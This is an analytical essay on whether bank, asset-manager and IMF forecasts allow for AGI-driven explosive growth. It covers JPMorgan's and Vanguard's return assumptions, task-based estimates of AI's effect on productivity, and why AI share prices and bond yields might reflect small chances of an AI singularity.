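Large asset managers publish long-term capital market assumptions, which are estimates of how much each kind of asset will return over the next decade or so, how much its price will swing, and how closely it will move with other assets. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Long-Term Capital Market Assumptions* cover more than 200 kinds of asset and strategy. A pension fund can use such estimates in a model to choose the mix of shares, bonds and private assets that should pay its pensions at the lowest risk.

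Small differences in expected returns affect how much a pension fund must set aside. To have $100 million in ten years, a fund that expects to earn 6.4% a year must set aside about $54 million today, while one that expects 7% needs about $51 million. Trustees have good reason to be cautious about assuming that AGI will bring much higher returns. If they did, they could set aside far less, but they would risk being unable to pay pensions if AGI didn't arrive.

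Forecasters often build up an estimate for shares from several parts:

return ≈ revenue growth + change in profit margins + cash paid to shareholders + change in valuation

Valuation here means the price that investors pay for each dollar of profit. If revenue grows by 5% a year, margins don't change, companies pay out 2.5% of their share price in cash each year and valuations fall by 1% a year, the annual return is about 6.5%.

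The method explains how JPMorgan could predict fair returns from a slow economy. The 2026 edition expected American growth of 1.8% a year, according to J.P. Morgan Private Bank, which explained that company revenue follows nominal growth, which includes inflation, and should outpace it. Nearly 30% of S&P 500 revenue also comes from abroad, according to Chase's *Top Market Takeaways*. JPMorgan forecast returns of 6.7% a year for large American stocks, despite an expected drag from high valuations. In J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *JP Morgan releases 2026 long term capital market assumptions*, its chief executive, George Gatch, described "an era of moderate growth, rising economic nationalism, and rapid AI-driven innovation", so he evidently saw no conflict between rapid progress in AI and moderate growth.

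JPMorgan raised many of its numbers in the 2027 edition, released on 19 October 2026. This table combines the new edition's figures, taken from 睿思网's *摩根大通资管2027长期假设* (2026), with the old edition's.

| Asset | 2026 edition | 2027 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Large American companies | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| 60% shares, 40% bonds | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Diversified hedge funds | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| Global infrastructure | 6.5% | 7.1% |
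| American property | 8.2% | 8.1% |

AI is part of the reason. JPMorgan organised the new edition around three forces: governments' push for domestic investment, higher productivity from AI, and changes in where capital flows. Kerry Craig, a strategist at the firm, said in Seoul that investment in AI and infrastructure could raise productivity and long-run profits (윤, 2026, *JP모간 "AI 투자 확대에 장기 기대수익률 상승⋯美 대형주 7.5%"*). The firm sees South Korea as an early winner from AI spending and raised its long-term growth forecast for the country by 0.3 percentage points to 2.7%.

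These are still forecasts of an ordinary economy. At 7.5% a year, $100 in American shares becomes about $206 in ten years. *JPMorgan’s 2027 Long-Term Outlook Places Bitcoin Ahead Of Stocks, Bonds, And Gold* (Faridi, 2026) reports that JPMorgan included Bitcoin for the first time, with a central forecast of only 10% a year, which is still higher than its forecast for any major share, bond or gold holding. JPMorgan also estimated that putting 30% of a portfolio into alternative assets such as private equity and property would add half a percentage point to the portfolio's return. JPMorgan sells funds that invest in those assets, so this estimate directly helps its business.

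### Vanguard's odds on an AI boom

In *AI and demographics*, an undated Professional Adviser article that Vanguard sponsored, the firm gave a 45–55% chance that AI would cause a surge in economic growth. It gave a 30–40% chance that AI would fall short while an ageing population slowed the economy, and a 10–20% chance that the future would be much like the recent past.

Vanguard (2025) wrote in its outlook for 2026 that AI could become "a transformative economic force" and that "the U.S. economy could eventually grow by 3%". That growth rate is slightly below the 3.5% that economists expected in the Forecasting Research Institute's near-AGI scenario, and about a tenth of the rate that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI.

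Vanguard also expects shareholders to get little of the benefit. InvestmentNews' *Vanguard warns AI boom may boost the economy* describes its three scenarios for American shares over ten years. In the base case, AI supports growth near its trend and shares return 5–7% a year. If AI proves more transformative than expected, they return 8–10%, but Vanguard thought this fairly unlikely. The third scenario is worse than the base case. Vanguard's *AI exuberance* puts the chance that AI disappoints and growth slows at 25–30%, and calls the firm's low forecast for technology shares "entirely consistent" with an AI-led economic boom. Vanguard reasons partly that prices already assume a lot of success, and that today's AI leaders may not be the eventual winners.

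Vanguard became more optimistic about the economy during 2026. In July, it predicted that American growth in 2027 would beat most forecasts because companies were investing in AI faster than expected (Vanguard, 2026). Its chief economist, Joe Davis, again warned of euphoria in parts of the share market. Vanguard sells bond funds as well as share funds, so it has less reason to promote AI than a firm that sells an AI fund.

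The table sets the main texts side by side.

| Text | What it contains about AGI or transformative AI | Date or probability | Effect on advice or forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks, December 2025 | A question about whether anyone will achieve AGI | None | A "moderate position" |
| Marks, February 2026 | Agents that replace labour, without the term AGI | Amodei's one to two years, for AI that builds its successors | Same advice |
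| Grady and Huang, January 2026 | "AGI is here, now" | 2026 | Founders can bring forward plans for 2030 |
| JPMorgan assumptions, October 2026 | Higher productivity from AI | A horizon of 10–15 years | American share returns up 0.8 points, partly because of AI |
| Vanguard, December 2025 | AI as a "transformative economic force" | 25–30% that AI disappoints | American growth could reach 3% |

### What would a 20% chance of AGI do to these forecasts?

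It depends on what AGI does to growth. Take the 1.8% that JPMorgan assumed for American growth in its 2026 edition, and suppose that it leaves AGI out. Now add a 20% chance that AGI arrives halfway through a ten-year forecast. If g is average growth over the ten years when AGI arrives, the new forecast is

0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × g

| Growth after AGI arrives | Ten-year average if it arrives (g) | Forecast with a 20% chance of AGI |
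|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 10% a year | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| 30% a year | 15.0% | 4.4% |

The first row uses the growth that economists expected in the near-AGI scenario, which raises the forecast by only 0.2 points. A forecaster could therefore give AGI a 20% chance and still publish an ordinary-looking number. A 20% chance of explosive growth would be much easier to notice because it would more than double the forecast.

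JPMorgan raised its growth forecast for South Korea from 2.4% to 2.7% because it expects the country to benefit early from AI investment. A chance of only about 2% that growth would jump to 30% after five years would have justified the same increase on its own.

These calculations treat each forecast as an average over everything that might happen. If the forecaster instead publishes the most likely outcome, a 20% chance of AGI wouldn't change the number. Vanguard's base case is its most likely outcome, so its other scenarios are useful. Even in the most optimistic of them, shares return no more than 10% a year.

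Share returns are a less reliable guide than growth, because AGI could raise or lower them. If shares return JPMorgan's 7.5% a year without AGI, and AGI again has a 20% chance, the average forecast depends on what shares return with AGI. A return of 25% a year would raise the average to 11%. If competition passed all the gains to customers and shareholders earned nothing, the average would fall to 6%. A 9% return, the middle of Vanguard's best scenario, would make it 7.8%, only slightly above JPMorgan's published forecast.

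JPMorgan's bond forecasts are also hard to interpret. The bank expects medium-term US government bonds to return 4.6% a year. Under the simplest theory of interest rates, that seems too low if there is a 20% chance of explosive growth. But an investor who accepts Maresca's newer model, in which safe rates fall, could think 4.6% is too high.

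## Do official and bank forecasts allow for explosive growth?

JPMorgan and Vanguard base their return forecasts on ordinary economic growth, which official forecasters also expect. Finance ministries and investors treat the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) forecasts as a common reference point. The latest edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) came out in October. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, and the American economy by 2.3% in both years.

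No official or bank forecast described here comes near the 20% growth that would count as explosive. The forecasters may still think explosive growth is possible. They usually publish one central path, which depends on their assumptions. The IMF's assumptions leave out most of what AGI might do.

### How AI enters the IMF's forecasts

The IMF published four sets of forecasts in 2026. Higher oil prices caused by a war in the Middle East lowered them, and spending on AI raised them. In January, before the war, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) predicted that investment in technology would keep supporting growth, though less strongly than before. In April, the IMF (2026) said its forecast did "not include direct effects of AI on productivity" and noted that many industries still made little use of AI. The IMF's July *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) assumed that the AI boom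 would slow and that productivity would get no "exogenous boost", meaning an extra increase that forecasters add by hand.

| Edition | World growth in 2026 | World growth in 2027 | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 3.3% | 3.2% | Technology boom slows but still helps |
| April 2026 | 3.1% | 3.2% | No direct effect on productivity |
| July 2026 | 3.0% | 3.4% | Boom slows, with no extra boost to productivity |
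| October 2026 | 3.1% | 3.4% | Boom in demand for AI slows |

The small improvement in October came largely from investment in AI infrastructure, as Lawder (2026) reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*. AI therefore affects these forecasts mainly through companies' spending on it. The IMF counts much less on AI making workers more productive, the effect that matters for explosive growth.

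Spending on AI can't raise growth for long unless the spending keeps rising. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, and its companies increase their spending on data centres from $1 to $2. That adds one percentage point to growth in the first year. If they spend $2 again the next year, the data centres add nothing to growth, because growth is the change in output. Imported chips don't count towards the output of the country that buys them.

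The IMF's figures for America fit this pattern. It estimated in January that technology spending had added about 0.3 percentage points to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025. In the fourth quarter the spending stayed strong, but imports offset its effect on output.

The countries that sell the equipment gained more. South Korea's economy grew at an annual rate of 7.5% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with the 1.8% the IMF had predicted. On average, the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) beat the IMF's forecasts by 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3. These surprises came from three months of exports of chips and other hardware, so they don't show that AI was doing more of the world's work.

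### The IMF's best and worst cases for AI

The IMF discusses AI's effect on productivity separately, as a possibility that could raise growth above its forecast. In January it estimated that rapid adoption could add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth in 2026, and between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year in the medium term. The range depends on how quickly companies adopt AI and how well prepared countries are to use it. The IMF repeated these numbers in April, citing its October 2025 edition. In July it described the same possibility without a number.

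Even the top of that range is modest. In April the IMF forecast that world growth would average 3.1% a year in 2028–31. Adding 0.8 points from AI would raise that to 3.9%, slightly above the pre-pandemic average of 3.7% from 2000 to 2019. The world economy would double in about 18 years at 3.9%, compared with about 23 years at 3.1%.

The IMF attached a condition to its 3.1% forecast, saying growth would stay mediocre "absent decisive policy actions or technological breakthroughs". AGI would surely count as a breakthrough, so someone who expects AGI in 2029 could accept the forecast as a fair description of a world without it.

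The IMF also considers what would happen if AI disappointed. Companies would cut their investment, AI shares would fall, and shareholders would feel poorer and spend less. In January the IMF cited a scenario in which a moderate fall in AI shares, as part of a wider tightening of credit, would take 0.4 percentage points off world growth in 2026. In October an IMF official again named a fall in AI shares as a risk, along with rising bond yields and cyberattacks.

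IMF officials expect AI to change work a great deal. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, called the effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami" in October and estimated that AI would over time improve, worsen or eliminate around 40% of the world's jobs. The next day, the IMF published a growth forecast of 3.4%. Her estimate and the forecast are compatible if the changes take many years, or if most of them make workers somewhat better at their jobs without replacing them.

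The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, is similarly cautious. In *How much will AI affect global growth?* (June 2026), it described a long slowdown in the growth that economies can sustain, and expected the slowdown to continue. It thought AI could help speed up productivity growth but called the impact "highly uncertain".

### Where the small numbers come from

Many estimates of AI's effect on growth follow a method that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice. AI makes some of the tasks cheaper. If the savings are small, the gain to the whole economy is roughly

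gain in productivity ≈ share of output affected × average cost saving

To find the share, Acemoglu started with an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the American economy. A study of computer vision suggested that only about 23% of such tasks would be worth automating within ten years, because setting up the technology costs money. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of output.

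For the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged the results of experiments in which AI helped people with writing and customer service, which suggested a saving of about 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up only a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving was about 14.4%. The result is

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought that even this might be too high, because the experiments used tasks that were easy to learn and had clear right answers. Allowing for harder tasks reduced the total to about 0.53%.

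The arithmetic is simple, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the inputs, which are now old. The experiments tested early chatbots and writing assistants. In May 2026, METR reported that newer models could complete software tasks lasting three hours. If AI could affect 30% of output and save 40% of the cost, the same formula would give a gain of 12% over ten years, or about 1.1% a year.

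Acemoglu also left out two effects that people who expect explosive growth consider essential. AI might create valuable new tasks, as earlier technologies did. He doubted that this would happen automatically and warned that some new tasks, such as manipulating people online, would do harm. AI might also speed up scientific research, but he did not expect that to have a large effect within ten years.

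Later work mostly kept Acemoglu's formula and changed the inputs. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a wider range of published estimates and found that AI could add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Their median was 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

Economists at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, made larger changes in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024). Filippucci, Gal and Schief allowed for faster adoption and for AI that could do more kinds of work. They also modelled how industries buy from one another, so that cheaper software lowers costs for a carmaker. The gains were limited because when one industry becomes very productive, its prices fall, and people spend more of their money on things like haircuts and nursing, where productivity rises slowly. These slower industries then make up more of the economy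 and hold back its growth. The economists estimated a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

American government forecasters have been closer to Acemoglu. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for Congress, put AI's contribution at about 0.1 percentage points a year in its February 2026 outlook. Goldman Sachs economists were much more optimistic in March 2023. They estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth for ten years once most companies were using it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of America's central bank, drew more extreme scenarios in addition to the estimate shown in the table.

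| Forecaster | Date | Extra growth, in percentage points a year | What would grow faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Under 0.07 | American productivity |
| Congressional Budget Office | February 2026 | About 0.1 | American productivity |
| Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas | June 2025 | 0.3 | American productivity |
| OECD economists | November 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | American productivity |
| IMF, best case | January and April 2026 | 0.1–0.8 | World output |
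| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | 0.07–1.24 | Productivity |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | About 1.5 | American productivity, after wide adoption |

These forecasters disagree a lot about AI, with the highest figure more than twenty times the lowest. But adding Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points to the IMF's forecast for America still gives growth of only 3.8% a year.

### Could this method ever predict explosive growth?

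Official and bank forecasts do not easily allow for explosive growth, even with inputs that describe AGI. If AI took over work that makes up half of all costs, and did it for free, the economy could produce the same goods at half the cost, or twice as many goods with the same resources. (The short formula would give a gain of only 50%, because it is accurate only for small savings.) If that doubling took ten years, it would add about 7% a year to growth. This would be extraordinary but well short of 20%, and it would end once AI had taken over the work.

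Explosive growth requires economic gains to produce further gains. A country that builds more factories still has the same number of workers to run them, so each new factory adds less than the last. If AI could run the factories, companies could spend their profits on more AI workers, which would produce more profits to spend on AI. AI systems that do research might also invent better technology, including AI systems that are better at research. A method that adds up one round of cost savings leaves out both kinds of feedback.

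Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined these arguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), along with nine objections, including regulation and shortages of things that AI can't easily replace. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

So the official estimates are small partly because of the question forecasters asked. Acemoglu's method is a reasonable way to estimate how much today's AI will save companies over ten years, but the results are little help in predicting what would happen if AI could do nearly all intellectual work.

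### Forecasters who have drawn a singularity

Some economists at official institutions have considered the question directly. In June 2025, Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Dallas Fed published a chart projecting American output per person to 2050. One path extended the long-term trend. In another, AI added 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which would leave people about 3% richer than on the trend path.

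The chart also showed two paths for a technological singularity, a point at which AI improves itself so quickly that the economy changes beyond recognition. In the benign path, output per person shoots upwards, and in the other, AI causes human extinction and output per person falls to zero. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving either path much weight and treated the modest boost as more reasonable. They didn't assign probabilities to any of the paths, so the chart isn't a forecast of either extreme.

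The IMF has published similar ideas outside its official forecasts. In December 2023 its magazine, *Finance & Development*, carried an article by Anton Korinek, the economist whose "A.G.I. or bust" remark Howard Marks later quoted. Korinek described three scenarios, including one in which AGI arrives within 20 years and another within five. He advised governments to prepare for all three because nobody knew which was right. IMF staff have since run their own scenario-planning exercise, described in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026).

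Growth above 10% also appears in academic work, such as Maresca's newer model of interest rates. A model like this is meant to show how interest rates would respond if growth took off, and an economist can build one without thinking a takeoff is likely.

### Most likely growth and average growth

Like Vanguard's base case, an official forecast of the most likely outcome can stay at 3% even if its authors take explosive growth seriously. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the economy grows by 3% next year and a 5% chance that it grows by 20%. The most likely outcome is 3%. The average is

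0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.85%

The 5% chance of explosive growth raises the average by 0.85 percentage points, but the most likely outcome stays at 3%. The median, the rate that growth is equally likely to exceed or fall below, also stays at 3%. Even a much larger chance would not change the most likely outcome.

| Chance of 20% growth | Most likely growth | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 3.0% |
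| 1% | 3% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 3% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 3% | 4.7% |
| 40% | 3% | 9.8% |

Investors need the average more than the most likely outcome, because their gains and losses depend on everything that might happen. A finance minister planning next year's budget may reasonably prefer the most likely outcome, because a budget based on the 9.8% in the last row would be badly wrong whichever outcome occurred.

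An average can also look ordinary because two extremes cancel out. If a forecaster combines the 5% chance of 20% growth with a chance of slightly over 0.8% that the economy disappears entirely, as in the Dallas Fed's extinction path, the average returns to 3%. This forecaster would publish the same number as one who was certain of 3% growth, despite expecting a far stranger future.

The IMF's forecast is probably closer to the most likely outcome than to an average of all possible outcomes. In July 2026 the IMF described the risks to its forecast as "tilted to the downside", meaning that growth was more likely to fall short of the forecast by a given amount than to exceed it by the same amount. An average would already reflect that tilt. The lack of explosive growth in the forecast is therefore weak evidence that the IMF's economists rule it out.

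Forecasters' view of the risks is somewhat better evidence of whether they allow for explosive growth. Suppose they gave a 30% chance to the scenario in which falling AI shares and tighter credit take 0.4 points off growth. That would lower expected growth by 0.12 points, but a 1% chance of 20% growth would raise it by 0.17 points, more than offsetting the fall. An economist who believed in that 1% chance, and counted it, would have some trouble saying that the risks from AI pointed downwards. War, trade disputes and government debt could still tip the overall balance downwards, but they would have to be very damaging to do so if the chance of explosive growth were 5% or 10%.

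The IMF made the same judgement about the longer term. In an April report with forecasts to 2031, it said that medium-term risks were "more firmly on the downside". The largest benefit from AI that it quantified was 0.8 points a year. Its economists may have thought explosive growth by 2031 extremely unlikely, or left it out because they had no accepted way to estimate its probability. Forecasters commonly set aside unprecedented events, and a list of risks written for finance ministers tends to concentrate on risks they can act on.

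## How can AI shares be so highly valued if growth is expected to be ordinary?

A company can double its profits in an economy that barely grows if the extra profit comes at the expense of others. This explains much of how AI share prices can be high while official forecasts put American growth at a little above 2% a year. Investors may also be paying for the chance of unlikely events, or paying too much.

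How high share prices look depends on which profits they are compared with. The forward price-earnings ratio divides a share's price by the profit that analysts expect over the next twelve months. For the S&P 500, this ratio was 23.1 in late October 2025, according to Butters, an analyst at the data company FactSet, and 22.2 in January 2026, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). By 5 November 2026 it had fallen to 17.7, its lowest since November 2023 and below its ten-year average of 19.1, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). It fell because forecast profits had risen by 34% since the start of the year, while share prices had risen by 7%. Two weeks earlier, before a sharp fall in the market, the index had been up 13.3%, still less than half the rise in forecast profits, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation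 Multiple Falls* (2026).

Another measure, CAPE, compares prices with average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), an article from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, put it near 39 in early November. On 20 November, the economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) that CAPE was still very high, although forward ratios had fallen a long way, especially for the Magnificent Seven.

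Dividing 39 by 17.7 gives about 2.2, so analysts expected the following year's profits to be roughly twice the average of the past decade. Part of the gap exists because analysts' forecasts usually leave out some costs. Investors in late 2026 were therefore paying an ordinary price for each dollar of forecast profit, but the forecasts were unusually high. The puzzle is where such profits could come from if the economy grows at its usual pace.

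### Profits can rise without a boom

Suppose that investors add $10 trillion to the value of AI companies. A standard formula gives the extra profit that would justify it:

value = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − growth of profits)

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require. If they require 8% and expect profits to grow by 4% a year, the gap is four percentage points, and the extra profit is

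$10 trillion × 0.04 = $400 billion

in the first year. The United States produces about $31 trillion a year, so $400 billion is roughly 1.3% of its output. With a gap of three points the figure would be $300 billion, and with six points it would be $600 billion.

None of this money has to come from new output. If employers paid AI companies $400 billion a year and cut their wage bills by the same amount, the economy could produce as much as before, with less of the income going to workers. AI companies could also take the money from rivals, though that would raise the price of AI shares without raising the market as a whole. Some of the money would come from customers abroad.

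Even if the whole $400 billion were extra output, adding it over ten years would raise growth by only about 0.13 percentage points a year, close to the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for AI. But shareholders would want compensation for a delay, so if the extra profits didn't start for ten years, they would have to begin at about 1.9% of output instead of 1.3%.

If this explanation is right, profits should grow much faster than the economy, and workers' share of income should shrink. Forecasters do expect profits to grow that fast. Investors also seem to expect workers to lose out, since most of those in BCG's survey thought AI would help growth but worsen unemployment. PIMCO infers from share prices that a small group of owners will probably capture most of the gains from AI.

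But the profits may not last. When a hyperscaler buys $100 of chips, the chipmaker might record $60 of profit at once, while the hyperscaler spreads its $100 cost over five years at $20 a year. Together they report an extra $40 of profit in the first year, even if the chips earn nothing, and $20 less in each of the next four years. Fast-growing spending on AI can therefore raise the whole market's profits for a while, even if AI has taken no income from anyone outside the market.

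### A small chance of an enormous payoff

An investor can also pay a high price for a company because of something that probably won't happen. Suppose that a company would be worth $1 trillion in an ordinary economy, and $20 trillion if AGI arrived and the company sold much of the world's labour. With a 2% chance of AGI, its value is

0.98 × $1 trillion + 0.02 × $20 trillion = $1.38 trillion

The unlikely outcome raises the price by 38% but doesn't change a forecast of the most likely growth rate, which is what official forecasters usually publish. Howard Marks calls this reasoning lottery-ticket thinking, and it is reasonable if the assumed probability is realistic.

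If share prices include the value of a small chance of a very large payoff, they should be high relative to the next year's expected profits, because most of that payoff would come later. They were high in October 2025, at 23.1 times expected profits. Twelve months later the ratio was 17.7, which makes a large premium for that chance harder to see. AI models kept improving over those months, which should have made the chance more valuable.

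Share prices should also jump when AGI starts to look closer. Andrews and Farboodi looked for such jumps on and around 30 dates when leading AI labs released major models. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no more than they did around randomly chosen dates, whether forecasters took the release as a sign of faster or slower progress. This is some evidence against a large premium, but it isn't strong, because Nvidia's price swings so much in a normal month that a modest effect would be hard to detect, and investors may have anticipated some releases.

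Some of the people deciding how much companies spend on AI may expect more than ordinary growth. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, who used a model of the economy to work out what growth would justify the large technology companies' AI spending. Together with the industry's own forecasts, the spending implied high expected growth, with a lot of uncertainty.

### Shares as insurance against AI

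The lottery calculation treats a dollar as equally valuable whether or not AGI arrives, which may be wrong. In a boom that made everyone rich, an extra dollar would matter less, so investors would pay less for shares that did well in it. If AI instead made most investors poorer, an extra dollar would matter more, so they would pay more for shares that did well then. *Hedging the Singularity* models the second possibility.

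Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, designed the paper but wrote only the preface without AI. According to the preface, AI agents produced the rest from a short outline, repeatedly testing and revising their work. Chen then picked the best of five drafts, ran more rounds of revision and corrected some errors by hand. Chen warns that one result, about when households would try to block AI, is wrong as written. The share price calculations don't rely on it.

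The model has two groups of people. A typical household earns wages and buys public shares. AI owners hold private stakes in AI companies. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in what AI can produce. When it happens, total consumption rises by 50% but the household's share of it halves, so the household ends up with

0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75

of what it had, a loss of a quarter. The AI owners get everything else. If the household began with 70% of all consumption, as in one of the paper's examples, the owners' consumption would more than triple.

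The household can't buy the owners' stakes, which are in private hands or in companies that don't exist yet, so public AI shares are its best protection. In Chen's example, AI shares pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% after it. Total dividends also rise by half, so AI shares pay 3.2 times as much as before and other shares only 1.2 times as much.

A dollar is also worth more to the household once it is poorer. With the degree of risk aversion that Chen assumes, losing a quarter of its consumption makes each extra dollar worth

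0.75⁻⁴ ≈ 3.2

times as much. An AI share therefore pays 3.2 times as much at a moment when money is worth 3.2 times as much, so the household counts that payment as about ten times an ordinary one. For other shares the figure is about 3.8. The household bids up the price of AI shares to get this protection. If it could buy the private stakes instead, most of the premium would disappear, so the premium should shrink whenever an AI lab sells its shares to the public.

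The table shows what each kind of share would cost as a multiple of its yearly dividends. Under the same assumptions but with no chance of a singularity, both would cost about 9.5 times their yearly dividends.

| Chance of a singularity each year | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares ÷ other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
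| 1%, with a one-in-five risk that it causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% chance each year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade. That is enough to double the price of AI shares relative to others, but it would add only about half a percentage point to average expected growth and would not change the most likely rate. A risk of extinction lowers the premium, because investors would not survive to benefit from their shares.

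The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The model treats all households as alike, and in the basic version the government doesn't help them after the singularity. If people expected it to tax the AI owners and share the money, they would need less insurance and AI shares would be cheaper. The model also assumes that today's public AI companies will be among the winners, which is far from certain. The size of the loss matters too. When Chen's agents tried a singularity that multiplied total consumption by ten but halved the household's, the household valued protection so highly that the model gave no finite price for AI shares.

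The paper cites as evidence that the Nasdaq has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, though it acknowledges that some of this reflects faster profit growth. The theory doesn't easily explain the fall in valuations during 2026. Better AI should have made people more eager to insure themselves, yet the Magnificent Seven's forward ratios fell particularly far. Fund managers don't describe AI shares as insurance in the surveys either, though Bank of America doesn't ask them about it. Demand for insurance probably explains some of the price of AI shares, but there is little evidence that it doubles the price.

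### Perhaps the shares cost too much

The simplest explanation is that investors have made a mistake. In that case growth could be ordinary, AI profits could disappoint, and people who bought at the top would earn poor returns for years. In October 2026, about as many fund managers thought AI shares were in a bubble as thought they weren't.

A forward ratio below its ten-year average seems to count against a bubble, but the ratio is only as good as the profit forecasts. If the 34% rise in forecast profits during 2026 turned out to be an error, the true ratio on 5 November would have been

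17.7 × 1.34 ≈ 23.7

which is higher than in October 2025. Anyone who thinks AI shares are overpriced should therefore argue with the analysts' profit forecasts, since investors are no longer paying an unusual price for each dollar of them. CAPE avoids the forecasts altogether, and it still makes shares look very expensive. Its weakness is that it will always do so when profits have truly and permanently jumped.

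Shares also look less cheap beside bonds. A ratio of 17.7 means companies expect to earn about 5.65% of their share price in the next year. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 4.86% in early November, according to The Culled Criterion, so shares offered less than 0.8 percentage points more. This comparison understates the advantage of shares a little, because profits tend to rise with inflation and the payments on an ordinary bond don't, but the extra return is still small for the risk.

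High share prices can also partly sustain themselves. In a 2026 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise, an AI boom mainly enriches wealthy households, who save more of their money as they get richer. The extra saving lowers interest rates, which supports both share prices and investment in AI. High prices in such a boom aren't necessarily a simple mistake, but they can be risky because they depend partly on the boom continuing.

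The market's fall since early October 2026 could be a bubble bursting, but prices also fall when bond yields rise or when investors learn something discouraging about a sound business.

### Different horizons

Economists and shareholders may be looking at different years. The IMF's forecasts stop in 2031, but a share is a claim on profits for as long as the company lasts. If investors require a return of 8% a year and profits grow by 4% a year, the first five years of profits make up about 17% of a share's value, and profits after the tenth year make up 69%. Investors could accept every official forecast to 2031 and still pay a high price for AI shares because they expect a boom later in the 2030s.

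This is possible in principle, but the people who look that far ahead don't seem to expect a boom. JPMorgan's forecasts cover 10 to 15 years and Vanguard's cover 10, and both firms predict fairly ordinary returns. Many share buyers have shorter horizons. The managers in Bank of America's survey look about seven months ahead on average, though even they need to care about the distant future if the people who will buy their shares do.

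Long-term real interest rates are another check on what investors expect. In the simplest theory, investors who expect a boom in the 2030s should demand higher rates now. Those rates have risen since 2020, but apparently not because of AI news. Christensen and Rudebusch used four models to estimate the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. Over the three-day windows around AI releases in the first half of this decade, their estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points.

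AI may have raised yields simply because technology companies are borrowing so much to fund it. Bond managers quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) said that this borrowing competes with the government's for investors' money. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) cautions that the effect should be strongest when the companies' bonds are close substitutes for government bonds, and that they have become less close substitutes since late 2025. A rise in yields caused by this borrowing would not be evidence that anyone expects a boom.

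In an early version of the study, short-term yields hadn't moved much around the releases. Farboodi said in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that this suggested bond investors expected AI's effects "in a few years". But those effects need not include faster growth.

### Why did bond yields fall when AI improved?

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi find that long-term US government bond yields fell around the 30 releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. Lower yields mean that investors were paying more for the bonds. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected general AI sooner. Falls this large would rarely happen by chance in the 15 trading days either side of a release, though the evidence is weaker over 30 days. An earlier version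 of the paper emphasised the pessimistic explanation that investors had lowered their forecasts of consumption growth. On the new figures, that would mean investors cut their forecasts of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points per release, or else lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi now acknowledge that these numbers are surprisingly large and that growth expectations may even have risen, since AI could enrich shareholders while making the people who buy bonds poorer and keener to save. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but not that investors expect any particular result.

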